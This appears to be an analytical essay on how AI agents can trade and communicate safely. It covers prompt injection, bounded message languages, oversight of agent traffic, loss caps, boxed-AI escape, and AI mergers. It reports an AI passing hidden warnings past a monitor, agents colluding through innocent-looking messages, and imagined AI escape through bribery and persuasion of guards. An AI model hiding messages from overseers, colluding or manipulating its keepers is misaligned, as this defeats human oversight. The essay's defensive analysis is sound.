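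The first step holds for trades, though gifts look like a counterexample. In a trade, Ana has to deliver something in return for payment, so news of the payment must be able to change what her agent does. But if Ben gives her $10 through a wrapper that accepts only deposits into her purse, she is richer without having done anything.

The change can be very small, though, because some trades need only a yes or no. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately value an item at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the gain would average $16.67 per pair. Now suppose they can only accept or reject a fixed price of $50. Both say yes a quarter of the time and then gain $50 between them on average, so the average across all pairs is $12.50. They therefore get three quarters of the possible gain from two one-bit answers,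 without either reading any text written by the other.

This works because both already know what the item is. Much of what people trade can't be specified in advance. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter by Miller, Peterson and Duettmann on cooperating with AI, points out that no one can practically write a contract covering every situation that might arise, so people leave gaps and rely on shared culture to fill them. A request to repair a roof or fix a program depends on this unstated meaning, and the bug-fixing agent that could receive only typed answers succeeded about a third less often. No fixed list of fields can hold everything a customer might mean. So the premise holds, but how much a message must be able to change varies widely with the task.

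### The sender controls only what the receiver has opened

Let $M$ be the set of messages an agent accepts, $A$ the set of actions open to it, and $f(m)$ the action it takes after message $m$. If $L(a)$ is the loss from action $a$, a hostile sender can do no worse than

$$\max_{m \in M} L(f(m)) \;\leq\; \max_{a \in A} L(a)$$

The right side has no term for the messages. Ben can write a million words to a component that can only accept or decline Friday at five, and he still gets one of two results. A richer language gives him more control only if it also expands the set of actions the component can take. The main flaw in the argument is that it equates rich messages with rich powers.

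The pessimist can reply that a few permitted actions may be enough for an attacker, since one mistaken approval can pay a fake invoice. Owners are also often wrong about which actions they have allowed. Peterson and colleagues describe The DAO, an investment fund run entirely by a program on Ethereum, a network whose members jointly run one another's programs. Hackers used a bug in the fund's program to take about $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Ethereum worked as designed, and the fund's program carried out requests that its code allowed. The community then released a version of Ethereum in which the theft had not happened, which Peterson and colleagues call a terrible precedent for a system meant to be governed only by its code.

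### Rice's theorem

People who claim that nobody can sort harmful messages from helpful ones often rely on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print Ana's diary. It could then be used to solve a problem that is known to be unsolvable:

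1. Take any program $P$, and ask whether it ever stops.
2. Write a new program $Q$, which runs $P$ with its output switched off and then prints the diary.
3. Give $Q$ to the checker. $Q$ prints the diary exactly when $P$ stops, so the checker's answer settles whether $P$ stops.

No algorithm can settle that for every $P$, so the checker can't exist.

The proof depends on being able to write $Q$, so its second step fails in a language that can't express arbitrary programs, such as CBCL, whose message templates are non-recursive. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that is sometimes too strict, such as the compiler in TACIT.

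However, messages can turn into programs without anyone intending it. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, consider what astronomers should do with a long message from another civilization. They note that even TeX, a system for typesetting equations, is a full programming language, and that a compressed message comes with unpacking instructions that a computer has to run. They advise humanity to send no code, only plain text, images and music in simple formats, which is much the same advice that LangSec gives programmers.

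A stronger argument for the premise than Rice's theorem is that the receiver's difficulty is mostly a lack of information about the sender, which would remain even if every program were easy to analyse. For example, whether Ben is really free only on Friday at five depends on his schedule that week, which isn't in the message. Neither a restricted language nor unlimited computing power can supply that missing fact.

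### Gullible models and bounded languages

Some researchers think the position is worse for agents built on language models. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. Developers can block each known attack, but there are endlessly many others.

Their explanation compares a model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant. The worker knows who is asking, what the job normally involves and what the rules are, and stops to ask a manager if something feels wrong. A model receives all of this flattened into one stream of text, and its training encourages it to answer confidently and to please. The comparison somewhat overstates how well people resist manipulation, since the essay itself mentions a caller who posed as a police officer and talked restaurant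 managers into strip-searching their employees.

Schneier and Raghavan write that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel could ever be immune. The public competition in which attackers beat all 13 leading models fits their view of present systems. It can't rule out better training as a solution, and attackers' success rates already differed widely between models.

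They expect designers to be able to make an agent any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A drive-through agent should be fast and secure, so its developers should train it narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager. This advice is sound, but the tradeoff looks less strict than they suggest. The typed shopping and calendar agents completed as many tasks as the undefended ones, because only the component that read strangers' text had to be narrow.

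O'Connor goes further and argues that oversight requires formal limits on what agents can express to one another, because agents increasingly extend their own means of communication and an overseer can't fully check messages in an unbounded language. This is a good practical recommendation, since an overseer of CBCL traffic knows exactly which kinds of request each agent made.

"Precondition" is too strong, since auditors and courts already oversee, if imperfectly, people who write to each other in ordinary prose. Bounded syntax doesn't guarantee oversight either. Foresight Institute recounts an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers found this cryptic, but a second AI correctly took it as a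 warning. A CBCL message can carry such a sentence as quoted text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents may coordinate in ways that look exactly like innocent conversation, even to an overseer who sees every message.

### Capping losses without judging messages

Ana doesn't have to recognize dishonest offers in order to limit what they cost her. Suppose an honest deal gains her $5, and a dishonest one can lose her at most $20. If a share $p$ of her deals are dishonest, her average result is

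$$5(1-p) - 20p = 5 - 25p$$

which is positive as long as fewer than one deal in five is dishonest. Ben may of course cheat every time once he finds a trick that works. Ana can deal with that by giving her agent a purse of $100 and no means of refilling it. No message can then take more than $100 from her through that purse, however persuasive it is. If she keeps refilling the purse, her total losses have no upper limit, but she can decide each time whether the trade has been worth it. She has to notice the losses first, and the people whose weaker agents got them worse prices in Anthropic's market did not.

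Caps work poorly for irreversible losses. Hippke and Learned consider an extreme case in which scientists run an alien AI inside a sealed computer on the moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. They argue that if the AI has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get out. That is true if the chance stays constant, but not if it falls quickly enough. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of an escape within a century is 63%. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Nobody knows whether the guards could improve that fast against an AI that is also learning.

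Leaked information is the more ordinary kind of irreversible loss, and limits on what each agent reveals don't reliably limit what the agents reveal together. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. One of Ana's agents might tell a courier that she is out every Tuesday morning, and another might tell a pharmacy which medicine to deliver. Both agents have kept to their limits, but someone who hears both facts may guess that she has a weekly hospital appointment. The pessimist's conclusion is most convincing here, because Ana can't lose more money than the purse holds, but the harm from a leaked fact depends on what other people already know, which she can't see.

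### Many players who hold one another in check

Peterson and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same concerns. They picture civilization as a network of people, institutions and programs that make requests of one another. Most of these requests are voluntary, and people tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit from, so civilization tends to change in ways that help some without harming others. They would rather add many separate AI systems with different aims to this network than try to give one dominant system the right goals. Choosing those goals would require answers to moral questions that people have disputed for thousands of years.

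The plan needs secure computers, because a player who can break into the others' computers doesn't need to ask them for anything. Peterson and colleagues argue that this security is achievable because formal security doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. A correct proof that no input can make a program overwrite its memory covers even inputs chosen by a superintelligence. They combine security with other methods. A principal, meaning whoever makes a request, can also choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, restrict what it may do, explain the request clearly, reward cooperation and watch the results. Each method can compensate for weaknesses in the others.

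They acknowledge that chip makers may have built secret trap doors into the hardware, which no proof about software can rule out, and that a processor owners could verify would be at least ten times slower. They also think most developers will refuse a security mechanism that reduces performance by even 3%, although Mozilla adopted sandboxes for libraries in Firefox that slow page loading by about that much. Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, puts some hope in cryptocurrency, where thieves attack so constantly that insecure software doesn't last long.

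This is the best-developed alternative to pessimism, but its central guarantee covers only break-ins. A clever player might still talk the others into bad agreements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence confined to a text channel might persuade its keepers to release it. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, though they find such gullibility implausible and propose experiments to measure it. In experiments with today's shopping agents, sales techniques alone steered the agents away from the best product. This suggests that Peterson and colleagues should worry more about persuasion, at least where software does the buying.

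### When the agents are digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as a detailed emulation of a human brain. Nobody has built such an emulation, so the arguments about how one would trade are speculative, though some apply equally to AI agents with long memories.

The bound on losses assumed that $f$, the rule by which an agent turns messages into actions, stays the same. An agent that learns from what it reads changes $f$ with every message. Something Ben writes today could affect how the agent treats Carol next year, in a decision it never opened to Ben's input. Duettmann defines a voluntary action as one that depends only on a player's internal logic, but this definition stops being useful when other players can rewrite that logic by talking. The agent could restore itself from a backup after each conversation, but it would forget whatever it had learned.

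A more able rival makes interaction more dangerous only where safety depends on judgement. If an agent can answer only yes or no to a fixed offer, even the most able rival can get only those two answers. Hippke and Learned imagine how an abler party would get past judgement. Their imprisoned AI offers its keepers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. The bargain seems reasonable, but once they accept it, they have started trading with the AI. It might also speak privately to a guard whose daughter is dying. These stories are not evidence, but they show why a series of individually sensible trades needs a limit on the total.

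Digital minds would have one defence that people lack, because they could test a message on a copy. The original would seal the copy in a sandbox, let it read the message, and check whether it still refused requests that the original would refuse. This would be better than asking the copy for its opinion, since a copy that the message had won over would sincerely recommend reading it. The test would still miss any effect that appeared later or in a situation the original hadn't thought to try.

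The copy should also not be able to tell that it is in a test. Otherwise, the message could include instructions to behave well until release. Schneier and Raghavan consider it a weakness that current models can't distinguish real deployment from a hypothetical question, but it would be an advantage here. Testing also raises a moral problem, because the copy is a mind too, and somebody has to decide what happens to it afterwards.

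Copying would help attackers at least as much. A rival who stole a copy of Ana's mind could try a million messages on it in private and send her only the one that worked. So security against theft would matter even more to digital minds than to people. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) similarly judge emulation comparatively safe for society as a whole if owners can protect their computing power, and destabilizing if computing power is easy to steal. They favour developing the technology openly if computers can be made secure, but think openness may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They tentatively expect that security is possible.

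### Isolation or merger

If trade stayed dangerous, agents might withdraw from it. Hippke and Learned say that a sufficiently cautious civilization would have to destroy any complex message from space unread. They still strongly encourage reading one, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. Isolation is also hard for a group to maintain, because no government can contain a message that amateurs can receive with their own telescopes. An agent that cut itself off would give up all the gains from trade while its competitors kept theirs, so isolation seems most likely where a single mistake could be fatal.

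Merging is the other way to avoid trading with strangers. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but managers and employees of the new firm may pursue their own interests. AI systems might escape that last cost. Suppose that A and B each have a utility function, a numerical measure of how much they value each outcome. They could build a third AI to maximize a weighted average,

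$$U = w\,U_A + (1-w)\,U_B$$

and hand over everything they own to it. They would need to verify its design only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. A whole society of AIs might in this way merge voluntarily into one. Minds that can't merge could instead modify themselves to share a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai notes that this might stop when only two groups are left, because there would be nobody to act as the third party.

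Dai's argument covers ordinary business costs and doesn't consider attacks. Hostile messages would add to the cost of trading, which seems to strengthen the case for merging, but a merger would also expose an agent to attack more than any other interaction could. If A can't safely evaluate B's offer of a used car, it is in a poor position to evaluate a design for the mind that will own all its property. One proposed safeguard is to build the new AI so that it acts entirely for A if B fails to hand over its assets, and entirely for B if A fails to. That removes the incentive to hold back assets, but it doesn't help if B has hidden a flaw in the design. Insecurity alone is therefore more likely to drive agents apart than to make them merge. Merging becomes attractive only if verifying a new mind is much easier than dealing safely with an old one, and today's neural networks give little reason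 to expect that, because nobody can read their goals off from their code.

The same result could come about in a less exotic way. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) suggests that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. The copies wouldn't need explicit utility functions, and they would have less reason than strangers to fear one another's messages.

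Either route would be bad for anyone left outside. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) answers the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that AIs would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. AIs that can merge would not need laws for that. Foresight Institute likewise warns that voluntary cooperation could break down if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world together. The institute hopes to make trade cheap enough to compete with merger. Agents with open source code could prove to each other how they will behave. For example, both sides could confirm in advance that Alice's agent will release her work as soon as Bob's arrives. The institute admits that such agents might also cooperate with one another better than with people.

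Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in the *Virginia Law Review* that the law let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both, and each side would have more to gain from continued trade than from attacking the other. Small deals also limit what either side can lose from a single deception. The proposal works only with AIs that still have a use for courts, and AIs that could merge might not.
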